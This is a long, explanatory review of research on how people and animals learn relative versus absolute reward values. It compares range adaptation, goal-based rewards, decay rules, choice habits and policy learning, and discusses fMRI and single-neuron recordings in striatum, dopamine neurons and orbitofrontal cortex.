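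The curve therefore depends on what people have been choosing. To fit the new data, the model needed one exponent for chosen outcomes and another for unchosen ones. Bavard and Palminteri suspect that attention is responsible, but the exponents describe the pattern without explaining it.

Participants also rated each option's average payoff on a slider from 0 to 100. Choices simulated from these ratings put the options in almost the same order as the real choices did (rank correlation of 0.99). So at least in this task, people's reports of what an option had paid were distorted in much the same way as their choices.

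### What the referees objected to

*eLife* published the peer reviews with the paper, and one referee objected that divisive normalisation had mostly been a theory of how people choose among options whose values they already know. Its effects show when three or more options compete, but the transfer test offered only two at a time. The referee cited two studies that favoured the divisive rule over the range rule when people chose among described options rather than learned ones.

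Bavard and Palminteri replied that they were asking how people store outcomes while learning. A third option can distort the stored values during learning, however many options appear in the later test. They also simulated learners that store absolute values and divide them only when choosing. These simulations matched people's accuracy in two-option and three-option learning trials less well than simulations using the other rules they tried. They ran this check after the fact, and such a learner could not produce the transfer choices anyway. The reply is convincing about learned values, but it leaves open whether people divide values when choosing among several options they already know.

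The same referee asked whether the range rule would still win if the narrow contexts lay at the top of the scale, between 50 and 86 points, instead of at the bottom. Bavard and Palminteri tested this with another 150 people, and the models ranked in the same order: absolute values scored −227, the divisive rule −160, the range rule −110 and its curved version −92.

They had no firm explanation for the slight preference for options that had been the best of three. They suggested that an option gets a bonus for beating two others, but not for beating only one.

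### A reward for reaching a goal

A person who finds the best symbol of a pair may feel successful whether it pays 10 points or 1. Molinaro and Collins, in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, built a model on this idea:

r′ = w × g + (1 − w) × r

Here g is 1 if the outcome was the best available and 0 otherwise, and r is the actual reward, scaled so that the largest reward in the experiment is 1. The learner uses r′ as the reward in the ordinary delta rule. With full feedback, it also computes g for the options it did not choose.

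In the task with 10-point and 1-point wins, w averaged 0.56. A 10-point win then counts as 1 and a 1-point win as 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.1, or about 0.60. Option A is therefore worth 0.75, B 0.25 and C 0.45. The learner prefers C to B, as it would with any w above 0.26. Unlike a purely range-adapting learner, it also prefers A to C.

The model can explain why people undervalue middle options without using a curve, because the goal is all or nothing. With w = 0.5, the 86-point options in Bavard and Palminteri's task are worth 0.93 and the best options of the narrow contexts are worth 0.75. The 50-point option in the middle of the wide set is worth 0.25, much closer to the worst option's 0.07. Molinaro and Collins simulated this task and obtained the same ordering, but they could not fit the model to the participants' data because they did not have it.

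They did fit it to three earlier sets of data, in competition with range adaptation and three other models:

| Data | People | Best fitted by the goal model | Best fitted by range adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins of 10 points or 1 point | 800 | 34% | 19% |
| Gains and losses of 1 euro or 10 cents | 60 | 45% | 52% |
| Gains and losses, with different odds | 75 | 50% | 39% |

The third set came from a different laboratory, and 47 of its 75 participants had schizophrenia or a related disorder. Those participants and the others made the familiar error. They chose a symbol that sometimes won over one that sometimes lost only 40% of the time when the winning symbol had been the worse of its pair and the losing symbol had been the better of its own.

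In the second set's task, the goal model is mathematically the same as the mixture of relative and actual outcomes that Bavard and colleagues preferred in 2018, and range adaptation amounts to their fully relative learner. Oddly, the mixture was clearly ahead in the original analysis, but range adaptation was slightly ahead in the reanalysis. The reanalysis fitted all participants together and allowed different learning rates for gains and losses, so the ranking seems to depend on such details, and small differences in the table probably mean little.

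### Testing the goal against the range

Molinaro and Collins therefore designed an experiment in which the two models predict different choices. Fifty people learned two contexts, each with three options that paid 14, 50 and 86 points on average. In each context, all three options appeared together 20 times, and the low and high options appeared as a pair 20 times. The contexts differed only in a third kind of trial, which paired the middle option 20 times with the low option in one context and 20 times with the high option in the other.

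If people rescale rewards by the range of the whole context, both middle options should be worth 0.5. The goal model predicts that the first will be worth more, because it was the best available option half the times it appeared and the second never was. With w at 0.46, the average in this experiment, the predicted values are 0.50 and 0.27.

When the test paired the two middle options, people chose the first one 76% of the time. On a slider, they rated it at 56 points and the other at 39, though both had given 50. The goal model best described 83% of participants, while range adaptation, even with its curve, best described 9%. A second sample of 55 people showed the same preference.

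Some versions of the range rule are consistent with this result. If people treat each pair on the screen as its own context, the first middle option scores 1 whenever it appears with the low option, and the second scores 0 whenever it appears with the high one. Their average values would be 0.75 and 0.25. Bavard and Palminteri's version works this way, taking the minimum and maximum from each trial.

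Molinaro and Collins anticipated this problem and ran a control experiment with 50 more people. The third option and its outcome stayed on the screen, but people could not select that option. The range was therefore the same on every trial, and people still preferred the first middle option. This is better evidence for the goal model, unless people ignored the option they could not select.

However, people also had good reason to choose the first middle option when it appeared with the low one, and almost never had reason to choose the second. Bavard and Palminteri had found that middle options gain value when people choose them more often, and they could fit this with separate curves for chosen and unchosen outcomes. Molinaro and Collins tested only a single curve. Their experiment shows that the plain range rule is incomplete, but the missing part could be either a reward for reaching a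 goal or an effect of choosing.

### Can reaching a goal really act as a reward?

The goal model assumes that people can learn from success itself. Molinaro and Collins (2026) tested this more directly in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*. Participants learned which of three keys to press for each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct press earned a point. In others, it produced an abstract image that the experimenters had just labelled as the goal.

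People learned from the goal images, which had no value outside the task, but less well than from points. With 54 participants, accuracy was 3 to 10 percentage points lower even when a block had only one goal image, and it fell further as the number of goal images rose to four. In a second experiment, 51 people learned better when one feature, such as colour, identified all the goal images than when they had to consider three features at once. Molinaro and Collins think people first hold goals in working memory, the small store of information a person can keep in mind at once, and later replace them with a simple rule that takes less effort.

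These experiments did not include a choice like the one between B and C, so they support the model's premise but do not directly test its account of relative values. They still make that account more plausible, because "find the better symbol" is a very simple goal. The model does not explain where goals come from. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues argue that people choose goals partly by how much they are learning.

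### When every reward is the same size

The usual range rule fails completely in the simplest experiments on relative value, in which each choice gives either one reward or nothing. Both contexts then contain outcomes of 0 and 1, so the minimum is 0 and the maximum is 1:

r′ = (r − 0) / (1 − 0) = r

In the 90/60/40/10 example, B is still worth 0.6 and C 0.4, so the learner prefers B. Range adaptation alone therefore cannot explain why people preferred C to the better-paying A in Klein and colleagues' third experiment, or why people and rats preferred C to the better-paying B in the parallel experiments.

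The goal model, as Molinaro and Collins fitted it, has the same problem. It sets g to 1 when the outcome equals the best in the context, so g is 1 for a reward and 0 for nothing. Any weighted average of g and r therefore equals r. The 2018 mixture also leaves such rewards unchanged, unless one of the contexts involves losses. All three models can explain why people preferred a symbol that could only lose money to one that could only win it, because the outcomes in those two contexts had different minimums and maximums.

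Some variants escape the problem. The table shows the values that each would eventually learn:

| Rule | A (90%) | B (60%) | C (40%) | D (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of the whole context | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Goal of getting the context's best outcome | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Range of each trial, with ties worth 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Division by the context's total average pay | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
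| Goal of picking the better option, w = 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The third rule takes the range from the two outcomes on the screen. If only one option gives a reward, it scores 1 and the other scores 0. If both outcomes are the same, the formula divides zero by zero, so each option is given a score of 0.5 by convention. An option's score is then always 0.5 plus half the difference between its outcome and the other one, which is Klein and colleagues' difference rule on another scale. To use this rule, a learner needs full feedback or a memory of what the other option last paid.

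Dividing by the context's total also produces a preference for C over B, but it makes C more valuable than A. That fits Klein and colleagues' third experiment but not the parallel experiments with rats and people. In the middle set of payoffs in those experiments, the rule would give C a value of 1 and A only 0.62, but people tended to choose A.

In the last row, the learner rewards itself for picking the option that is better overall, even on trials when that option pays nothing. This is arguably closer to the idea of a goal than the formula Molinaro and Collins used. It correctly predicts that people in the parallel experiments prefer C to B and A to C. But it cannot explain Klein and colleagues' third experiment unless the reward for success grows with the gap between the two options, because A and C were each the better option in their pair.

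Combining range adaptation with a reference point also works. When rewards are 0 or 1, rescaling leaves them unchanged, so the effect comes entirely from subtracting the reference point.

### Which rule fits which task?

For rewards of different sizes, the evidence favours a mixture of actual rewards and a relative signal that mostly ignores size. The relative signal is needed to explain the reversals, and the actual rewards are needed to explain the influence that large rewards still have. Range adaptation describes the relative part better than dividing by a sum, at least for values that people learn from experience. The goal model does about as well as range adaptation with pairs of options and better with sets of three, where it needs no curve.

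When rewards are the same size, the learner has to subtract an average or compare the two outcomes of each trial. A formula like Hayes and Touchard's, which combines the range of the whole experiment with the range of the current trial, could cover both kinds of task. In the 90/60/40/10 example, it gives C a higher value than B when the trial's range has a weight above 0.4, if ties count as 0.5. In the task with 10-point and 1-point wins, equal weights give C a value of 0.41 and B a value of 0.25. But the formula would still value middle options too highly, and the learner would have to know or remember the outcome of the unchosen option.

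Wagner and colleagues dispute the assumption, shared by all these rules, that the preference for C comes from how learners value outcomes. Across nine new datasets and six older ones, they found that a model that learns from actual rewards and tends to repeat earlier choices fitted better than the rescaling and goal models they tested.

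## Could the preference arise without relative values?

The preference could arise without relative values in some experiments, but probably not in all. A learner that adds up rewards, overlooks some outcomes or repeats familiar choices can prefer C to B without comparing either with the option it was paired with. People probably do all of these things to some degree, but these tendencies do not explain why people and starlings preferred C to an equally good B after sampling both equally often.

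### Adding up rewards

The delta rule estimates an option's average reward. The decay rule keeps a total instead, which fades over time. For the option the learner has just chosen, the updates are:

Delta rule: Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Decay rule: Q ← (1 − d)Q + r

Here d is the share of the total that fades on each trial. Suppose a learner keeps choosing one option, which pays 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0. Starting from zero with α = 0.2, the delta rule ends at 0.34. With d = 0.2, the decay rule ends at 1.72, exactly five times as much before rounding. The rules differ only in scale until the learner chooses something else. The delta rule then leaves the first option's Q unchanged, while the decay rule shrinks it to (1 − d)Q. Under the decay rule, an option therefore keeps a high total only if the learner keeps collecting rewards from it.

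In the 90/60/40/10 example, suppose both pairs appear equally often, the learner sees only the chosen outcome, and it picks the better option 80% of the time. It then collects a reward from B on 6% of all trials and from C on 16%. With d = 0.1, the totals level off at about 0.6 for B, 1.6 for C and 3.6 for A. This learner prefers C to B but also prefers A to C, as people often do.

Don and colleagues tested whether people are sensitive to such totals. The options in one pair paid on 65% and 35% of trials, and those in the other paid on 75% and 25%. The 65/35 pair appeared twice as often. Most people later preferred the 65% option to the 75% one. Neither absolute nor relative values explain this preference, since the 75% option paid more often and had a larger advantage over its partner.

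Worthy, Otto and colleagues (2018) had used the same design in *A Case of Divergent Predictions Made by Delta and Decay Rule Learning*, with 33 people who saw the common pair 100 times and the rare pair 50 times. Given how often they picked each option during training, they would have collected about 47 rewards from the 65% option and 26 from the 75% option. In the test, they chose the 75% option only 40% of the time. The decay rule fitted 28 of the 33 people better than the delta rule did.

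Another of their results is harder to explain by total rewards. When people chose between the 75% option and the 35% option from the common pair, they took the 75% option only 43% of the time, although it had given them more than twice as many rewards in training. Familiarity with the common pair may have mattered too.

People might also favour a common option because they are used to picking it. Don and Worthy (2022), in *Frequency effects in action versus value learning*, tested this by training people on one option at a time, so they had no choices to repeat. The preference for the more common option weakened but did not disappear. People's ratings of how likely each option was to pay followed the same pattern as their choices.

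The effect also depends on how predictable the rewards are. In *Capturing Strategic Shifts in An Uncertain World*, people preferred the more valuable option when rewards varied little and had no significant preference when rewards varied moderately. *Distributional Dual-Process Model Predicts Strategic Shifts in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* reports that when rewards varied more, people relied more on how often an option had rewarded them.

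Reward totals influence some choices, but they cannot account for the whole preference for C. In the forced-sampling experiments, people saw B and C pay equally often and still preferred C. Totals also do not readily explain the preference under full feedback. If the learner in the example adds up both outcomes on every trial, B's total levels off at 3 and C's at 2, so the learner prefers B.

### Overlooking the other outcome

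Totals could still favour C under full feedback if people pay less attention to the option they did not choose. A learner that always notices the chosen outcome would prefer C if it missed more than half of the unchosen outcomes.

In 2025, Touchard and Hayes tested this idea with an eye tracker in *Can Visual Fixations Explain Context-Dependent Reinforcement Learning?* Fifty students learned four pairs of symbols worth an average of 15 and 18 points, 21 and 24, 27 and 30, and 33 and 36. Each pair appeared 30 times with full feedback. The students then chose between all possible pairs without feedback.

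Touchard and Hayes made three predictions:

- People would prefer options that had been the better of their pairs, even over options that paid more.
- They would look at outcomes less as learning went on, and less at unchosen outcomes than at chosen ones.
- Models with relative values would predict choices better than a model that added up the outcomes people had looked at.

The first prediction was correct. People chose the higher-paying symbol only 39% of the time when it had been the worse of its pair and the lower-paying symbol had been the better of its own. The two symbols' average pay differed by 3 to 15 points.

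The second prediction was only half right. People looked at outcomes less as the task went on, but they looked at unchosen outcomes almost as often as chosen ones (the difference was not significant, p = 0.29). The model of uneven attention produces the preference only if the gap is larger than this.

To test the third prediction, Touchard and Hayes compared eight models. Half stored only absolute values, and the others mixed them with relative ones. Each kind used either the delta or the decay rule, and learned either from every outcome or only from those the person had looked at. The table gives their total BIC scores, where lower is better:

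| Values | Rule | Learns from every outcome | Learns only from outcomes looked at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Delta | 13,819 | 13,774 |
| Absolute | Decay | 13,501 | 13,962 |
| Mixed | Delta | 10,713 | 11,069 |
| Mixed | Decay | 10,800 | 11,378 |

Adding relative values improved the score by about 2,600 to 3,100 points, while changing the learning rule changed it by no more than about 320. The model of totals with uneven attention scored worst and best described only two participants. A mixed model best described 80% of participants.

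This is strong evidence against that explanation, though eye movements are an imperfect measure of attention because people can look at a number without taking it in, or read it with their peripheral vision. None of the eight models included a tendency to repeat earlier choices, so the comparison provides little evidence about habit.

### Repeating familiar choices

A person may pick C again simply because they have picked it many times before. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* calls such a tendency "value-free" because it does not depend directly on past rewards.

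Wagner and colleagues model it with a choice trace, H, which the learner keeps for each option alongside its absolute value, Q. After each choice, the traces in the current context change as follows:

H_chosen ← H_chosen + α_H(1 − H_chosen)

H_unchosen ← H_unchosen + α_H(0 − H_unchosen)

The trace, H, is a running average of how often the learner has picked the option when its context appeared. The learner chooses by applying softmax to Q + H instead of Q alone.

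With β = 1.54 and full feedback, a learner in the 90/60/40/10 example picks the better option of each pair about 80% of the time. The traces of A and C therefore settle around 0.8, and those of B and D around 0.2:

| Option | Value (Q) | Choice trace (H) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.70 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

This learner chooses C over B 65% of the time and A over C 68% of the time. Its information about what each option pays is exact, and it doesn't need feedback on what the unchosen option would have paid.

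Wagner and colleagues tested the idea by varying how often people met or chose the options. The table shows four of their tasks, all with full feedback, and how many people chose C over A the first time the two appeared together. The top row combines three versions with slightly different odds:

| A, B | C, D | Times each pair appeared | Relative values favour | Chose C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
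| 70%, 50% | 70%, 20% | 30 and 30 | C | 73% |
| 70%, 50% | 70%, 40% | 50 and 30 | C | 29% |
| 76%, 56%, altered early feedback | 60%, 40% | 30 and 30 | neither | 50% |
| 76%, 56% | 60%, 40% | 30 and 30 | neither | 17% |

The 29% is the most striking result. C had beaten its partner by more than A had, yet people preferred A, whose pair they had seen 50 times, to C, whose pair they had seen 30 times. Relative values alone do not predict this preference, but a choice trace that builds up slowly does. If someone picks the better option 80% of the time and the traces start at zero, A's trace ends 0.15 higher than C's when α_H is 0.02, but only 0.03 higher when α_H is 0.1.

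However, A had also given about 35 rewards during learning and C only about 21, so a learner that adds up rewards would prefer A too. The task shows that extra experience can outweigh relative value, but it doesn't show whether the extra choices or the extra rewards were responsible.

The two bottom rows had the same payoffs but different early feedback. When Wagner and colleagues altered the feedback to make A harder to identify as the better option, people picked A and C about equally often during learning and showed no preference between them afterwards. Without that change, people had a clearer favourite in the rich pair and later preferred A. This fits the habit explanation, but changing the feedback could also have affected how much people thought A was worth. Only 30 people saw the altered feedback, so the true share choosing C could have been anywhere from 31% to 69%.

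Across all 15 datasets, options that people had chosen more often during learning tended to be preferred in the transfer test. The correlation was 0.62 among 25 pairs of options with equal average pay. But people also choose an option often because they already value it, so the correlation cannot show that repetition caused the preference. Klein and colleagues had found no such effect in their equal-pay pairs, but they had little data per person.

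People also rated the options they had picked more often as more likely to pay, or as paying more (correlation 0.43 for options with equal average pay). A pure habit would not change these beliefs. In the model, for example, the habit trace never alters Q, the learned value of an option. Either choosing an option makes people think better of it, or people chose it more often because they already thought it was better.

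The model with a choice trace also fitted better than its rivals, but those rivals had no choice trace. People tend to repeat choices during learning, so adding a trace could improve the fit of almost any of these models. A fairer test would compare absolute and relative learners that both have a trace.

Habit alone also fails to explain the forced-sampling results, since people in that procedure preferred C to an equally good B after making few choices. But they did not prefer C when B paid clearly more, whereas people who had chosen freely did. This difference would make sense if habit strengthens an existing preference for C, although the two procedures differed in other ways.

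### Learning what to do

A learner may also learn directly how to act, without estimating what options are worth. This is called policy learning. In its simplest form, the learner stores a separate rule for each pair of options, such as "when A and B appear, pick A 80% of the time", and adjusts it as rewards arrive.

In the 90/60/40/10 example, this learner comes to pick A from one pair and C from the other. It has no rule for options it hasn't seen paired before, such as B and C, so it chooses between them at random.

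Policy learning would explain why people were indifferent between A and C in Klein and colleagues' first kind of test. In the second kind, A and C were equally good, but C had beaten its partner by a wider margin, and people immediately preferred C. Policy learning cannot explain that preference, so Klein and colleagues rejected this account.

Their argument works only if the policy belongs to the pair. A learner could instead store one strength per option, which says how readily to pick that option wherever it appears. In a common version called a policy gradient, the average change in the strength of a pair's better option is:

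α × P(better) × P(worse) × (difference in average pay)

The strength of the worse option falls by the same amount. If the learner starts by choosing at random and α is 0.4, the strengths of A and C rise by 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03 per trial, and those of B and D fall by 0.03. The learner soon prefers C to B and is indifferent between A and C. The learner also passes Klein's second kind of test, because strengths grow faster when the margin is wider.

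An actor-critic model works in a similar way but has two parts. The critic learns the average reward in each context, and the actor strengthens a choice when its reward is above that average and weakens it when its reward is below. If the learner picks the better option 80% of the time, its average reward is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84 in the rich context and 0.34 in the poor one. The reward for C is then 0.06 above the average for its context, and the reward for B is 0.24 below the average for its own. Over ten trials with each pair, the learner picks C eight times and B twice, so the strength of C rises by 0.48α and that of B falls by 0.48α.

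The evidence for actor-critic learning is mixed. An actor-critic model did fairly well on the gains and losses that Palminteri and colleagues studied, but the version that Klein and colleagues fitted did not predict people's choices in new pairs well. Actor-critic learning is also hardly an alternative to relative learning, because it still compares each outcome with the average of its context, even though it stores tendencies to act rather than values.

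### How much can a good fit show?

All these models assume that a learner reduces its experience to a few numbers and updates them in a simple way. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on 862 people in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*. In each block of 150 trials, participants chose among four options whose payoffs drifted between 1 and 100 points, and saw only the outcome of the option they chose.

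The researchers started with the best simple model they could find, which combined a delta rule with forgetting and a tendency to repeat the last choice. They then replaced its equations with small neural networks, which can learn almost any formula, and gradually gave those networks more information. They trained each model on 690 people and used it to predict the choices of 86 others:

| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
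|---|---|
| Best simple model | 60.6% |
| Same structure, but with any formula for the updates | 60.8% |
| Updates can also depend on what the learner has stored about the other options | 65.4% |
| Updates can depend on a memory of past rewards and choices | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted neural network | 68.3% |

Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Better formulas hardly helped, so the simple model's main problem was that it included only the reward and the option's previous value, while people's responses to a reward also depended on other things.

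Suppose one option gave 40 points and then 60, while another gave 80 and then 60. A running average favours the second, but people were more likely to repeat a choice whose reward had just risen. The model with a memory reproduced this pattern. Its memory tracked both recent rewards and the general level of reward over a longer period, and it changed how strongly the model responded to the next reward. The same reward could therefore count for more in some circumstances than in others, much as it does in relative learning.

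These results show that a model can be the best of dozens of simple ones and still miss much of what people do. They do not show which explanation of the preference for C is right, because the task had no separate contexts and no transfer test. Eckstein and colleagues also fitted one model to everyone, and they accept that differences between people may account for some of the improvement.

A model can also fit choices well without describing the process that produced them. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) reanalysed seven datasets from 594 people who had learned from rewards. A fast process based on working memory and a slower one resembling habit explained their choices best, and neither was a standard reinforcement learning rule. If researchers had compared only versions of the delta rule, one of those versions would still have fit best.

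Researchers often simulate choices from each model and check whether the fitting procedure identifies the model that produced them. Wagner and colleagues did this for four of their datasets. This check can show that the procedure can tell the models apart, but not that any of them is correct. Fitting is more informative when the models predict different choices in a test that the researchers did not use for fitting.

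### An experiment to separate the explanations

The best experiment would control how often people choose each option, how often they see it pay and how it compares with the option shown beside it. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* describes a task that does part of this. Two shapes were each worth five points, but someone who always took the better option would have picked one 30 times and the other only 10. The less-chosen shape had also appeared 30 times beside a better one, so its relative value was low too.

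A stronger design would keep the 90/60/40/10 payoffs and show each pair 40 times with full feedback, but let people select only one of the two options on each trial. The researcher could then decide how often they picked B and C. Asking people to type in both outcomes before moving on would ensure that they noticed them. A final test between B and C, without feedback, would separate the explanations:

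| Choices during learning | Absolute values | Relative values | Absolute values plus habit | Total reward from chosen options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B 8 times, C 32 times | B | C | C | C |
| B 32 times, C 8 times | B | C | B | B |
| Both 20 times, then C another 40 times with no reward or feedback | B | C | C | B |

The top row resembles an ordinary experiment, in which a preference for C could have several causes. In the middle row, people have picked B more often and collected about 19 rewards from it and three from C. If they still prefer C, neither habit nor total reward can be the reason. The bottom row separates habit from total reward, because the extra choices of C can build a habit without adding rewards.

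The design would not distinguish relative values from an actor-critic model, which also predicts a preference for C in all three rows. Forced choices may also create weaker habits than free ones. To avoid this second problem, a researcher could add a third, poorer option to the rich context and make A unavailable on most trials, as Bavard and Palminteri did. People would then often choose B freely, while still seeing that A paid more.

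## What do brain recordings show?

Activity in the brain's reward areas often depends on how a reward compares with its alternatives, as relative learning would require. These recordings don't establish why people choose C over B, because some of them also reflect absolute rewards, and the brain can sometimes undo the comparison before it makes a choice.

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, much like the prediction error in the delta rule. They release dopamine in the striatum, deep below the cortex, where it probably adjusts the connections between neurons and so changes later choices. The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, contains neurons whose firing reflects the value of the available options. This division of roles is a simplification. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors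 in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine in rats also tracks errors in predicting cues that have no value. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* found that dopamine release in mice grows with the size of an unexpected drink, but more weakly in the prefrontal cortex than in the striatum.

Most studies of people use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by several seconds. Each measurement averages over a small block of tissue containing a huge number of neurons. A scan can show that activity in a region rises and falls with some quantity in a learning model, but not which neurons produce the signal or whether people would choose differently without that activity.

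### A signal for the difference between two outcomes

Klein's team scanned 24 people in their second experiment. Their difference rule learns from this prediction error:

error = (r_chosen − r_unchosen) − (Q_chosen − Q_unchosen)

A learner that updates two absolute values needs something else, a signal that goes up whenever either option pays more than expected. The two accounts therefore disagree about the unchosen option. The table shows whether activity should rise (+) or fall (−) with each quantity, and what Klein and colleagues found in the striatum:

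| Quantity | Updating absolute values | Updating the difference | Striatum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen outcome | + | + | + (p = 0.004) |
| Unchosen outcome | + | − | − (p = 0.0006) |
| Expected value of the chosen option | − | − | − (p = 0.107) |
| Expected value of the unchosen option | − | + | + (p = 0.045) |

All four signs match the difference rule, although one effect was not reliable. When the researchers combined the two expected values into a single expected difference, activity fell as that difference grew (p = 0.01). Several other regions also responded to the difference between the outcomes, but none of those tested showed the matching effect of expectation.

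People whose striatum responded more strongly to the expected difference also made first transfer choices that the difference rule predicted better (p = 0.035). This evidence is tentative because the sample included only 24 people.

There is another way to read the signal. Suppose the brain stores absolute values and computes an ordinary prediction error for each option. Subtracting one error from the other gives:

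(r_chosen − Q_chosen) − (r_unchosen − Q_unchosen)

This is the same quantity as before with the terms reordered. A scan that averages over neurons could show this difference if some neurons responded to a good outcome from the chosen option and others stopped firing after a good outcome from the unchosen one. So the finding is good evidence that the striatum compares outcomes, but weaker evidence that the brain stores only the result of the comparison.

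Klein and colleagues also searched the whole brain for a signal that could update absolute values, which would appear as activity that rose with both outcomes. Even with a lenient threshold, they found only one such region, in the primary visual cortex. Its activity also fell as the expected value of the chosen option rose, but not reliably as that of the unchosen option did. The outcomes were shown as green and red frames, so this region may have been responding partly to colour.

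The brain may have an absolute signal that these recordings missed. Failing to detect a signal is weaker evidence than finding a reliable effect in a predicted direction, because a real signal can go undetected for many reasons. For example, if half the neurons in a block of tissue fire more after a reward and the other half fire less, their average activity may not change. Klein and colleagues suggest that the brain may represent absolute values too briefly for fMRI to detect before converting them into relative ones. They think magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from moment to moment, might detect them. People's usual preference for A over C also suggests that they store some absolute information.

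### When avoiding a loss looks like a win

Palminteri and colleagues scanned their 28 participants during the task with gains and losses of 50 cents. They first located areas where activity followed the values and prediction errors of the absolute model, which were the ventral (lower) striatum and two areas in the middle of the prefrontal cortex. Then they tested whether the absolute model or the reference-point model better explained the activity in those areas. Choosing the areas this way favored the absolute model, but the reference-point model still explained the activity better, with a probability of 0.97 that it was the better description for more people. The comparison did not include any other relative models.

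A simpler analysis compared brain responses to the outcomes without using a model. With partial feedback, the ventral striatum responded more to winning 50 cents than to winning nothing, but its responses to avoiding a loss and suffering one did not clearly differ. Those two outcomes did produce different responses in the anterior insula, a folded part of the cortex that earlier studies had linked to punishment. With full feedback, the ventral striatum responded to an avoided loss much as it did to a win, and the insula no longer responded to losses.

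This fits the behaviour well, since people preferred the losing option C to the winning option B only after full feedback. The cause is less certain because someone who avoids a loss with full feedback usually sees the other symbol lose 50 cents at the same moment. The striatum may have responded to that immediate contrast rather than to an average learned over many trials.

### The same piece of apple

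Recordings from single neurons avoid the averaging problem, but they usually come from only a few animals. In an experiment published in 1999, monkeys saw pictures that signaled which food was coming. They preferred raisins to apple and apple to cereal in at least 90% of choices. Each block of trials used only two of the foods, so apple was the worse food when paired with raisins, like B, and the better food when paired with cereal, like C.

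One neuron in a monkey's orbitofrontal cortex fired strongly before the apple when the other food was cereal, but not when the other food was raisins. Of 65 neurons that distinguished between the foods, 40 fired differently depending on which foods were paired. Twenty-seven of these fired more for whichever food the monkey preferred, and 13 for whichever it liked less. Nearly all the remaining 25 responded to the raisins or to the cereal regardless of the alternative, so the same area held both kinds of information. The striatum contains similar neurons. Cromwell, Hassani and Schultz report in *Relative reward processing in primate striatum* that nearly half of the neurons they studied in macaques changed their response to a reward when the other reward in the block changed.

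Dopamine neurons also respond to a reward according to what else the animal might have received. In *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons*, Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz (2005) taught two monkeys what various pictures predicted. After one picture, the monkey got 0.05 or 0.15 ml of juice, equally often. After another, it got 0.15 or 0.50 ml, also equally often. Across 53 neurons in one of the monkeys, 0.15 ml raised activity when it was the larger of the two possible amounts and lowered it when it was the smaller.

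An ordinary delta rule predicts this result. The monkey should expect 0.10 ml after the first picture and 0.325 ml after the second, so 0.15 ml is more than expected after the first and less than expected after the second. Prediction errors are always relative to an expectation, but the value estimates they train can still be absolute, so this result doesn't show that the monkey learns relative values.

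### When a tenfold difference disappears

Another of Tobler and colleagues' results does go beyond what the delta rule predicts. Three pictures each signaled a 50% chance of juice, with a different amount for each picture: 0.05, 0.15 or 0.50 ml. When the juice came, it exceeded the expected amount by 0.025, 0.075 or 0.25 ml. Yet the 57 neurons recorded in one monkey responded almost identically to all three amounts.

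The neurons could respond differently to these amounts. When juice arrived without any picture, 43 of 55 neurons fired more for 0.50 ml than for 0.05 ml. They had apparently adjusted their sensitivity to the amounts possible on each trial. Tobler and colleagues could not determine exactly what the neurons had adjusted to, though the gap between the two possible amounts seemed to matter more than their average. The researchers also could not say whether the dopamine neurons rescale the signals themselves or receive signals that other neurons have already rescaled.

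Would rescaled errors lead a learner to the wrong values? Not necessarily. Suppose it divides each error by the range of possible rewards:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q) / range

An option's learned value, Q, settles on average at the option's true average reward, whatever the range of rewards, because that is where the error r − Q (reward minus learned value) averages zero. Dividing the error by the range changes only how quickly Q reaches that average. Range adaptation, as the learning models define it, rescales the reward before subtracting Q, so Q ends up on the new scale. In this experiment, both versions predict equal responses when the juice arrives.

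The neurons fired more for pictures that predicted more juice, which suggests that, at least at that moment, they still carried information about the actual amounts. If the brain had rescaled everything, each picture would have had the same value, 0.5, halfway between nothing and the best possible outcome. This evidence isn't decisive, because the pictures appeared in mixed order and the brain could have been scaling them against each other.

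In recent recordings from mice, described in *Reward-reset interval timing drives patch foraging decisions through neural state transitions*, dopamine responses in the striatum were larger for rewards that came later in a visit to a feeding port. The responses also varied with the rate of reward in the current context.

### Neurons that stretch their scale

In 2009, Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis discovered range adaptation in the orbitofrontal cortex. The monkeys chose between two juices that came in varying amounts. Some neurons, known as offer value cells, follow the value of one of the juices, and their firing fits a simple formula:

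firing rate = baseline + span × (value / range of values)

The span is the difference between a cell's firing rates for the lowest and highest values. With a span of 20 spikes per second, each unit of value adds 10 spikes per second when values run from 0 to 2, but only 2 when they run from 0 to 10. In a lecture on this work, Padoa-Schioppa (2010) compared 937 offer value responses across ranges from 2 to 10 and found no significant difference in span, as complete rescaling predicts.

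The same lecture describes these neurons as "menu invariant", meaning their response to a juice does not depend on which other juice is on offer. This seems to conflict with the result for raisins and apple. One possible reason for the difference is that the monkeys in the food experiment were offered the same two foods for a whole block, which gave the neurons time to adapt to the pair.

Later evidence suggests that the rescaling is only partial. *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys* reports that orbitofrontal neurons adapted partly to the rewards in the current block and partly to the broader range of rewards that the monkeys had received in the past. Both sets of rewards influenced the monkeys' choices in a similar way. A learner that mixes absolute and relative values would behave roughly like this.

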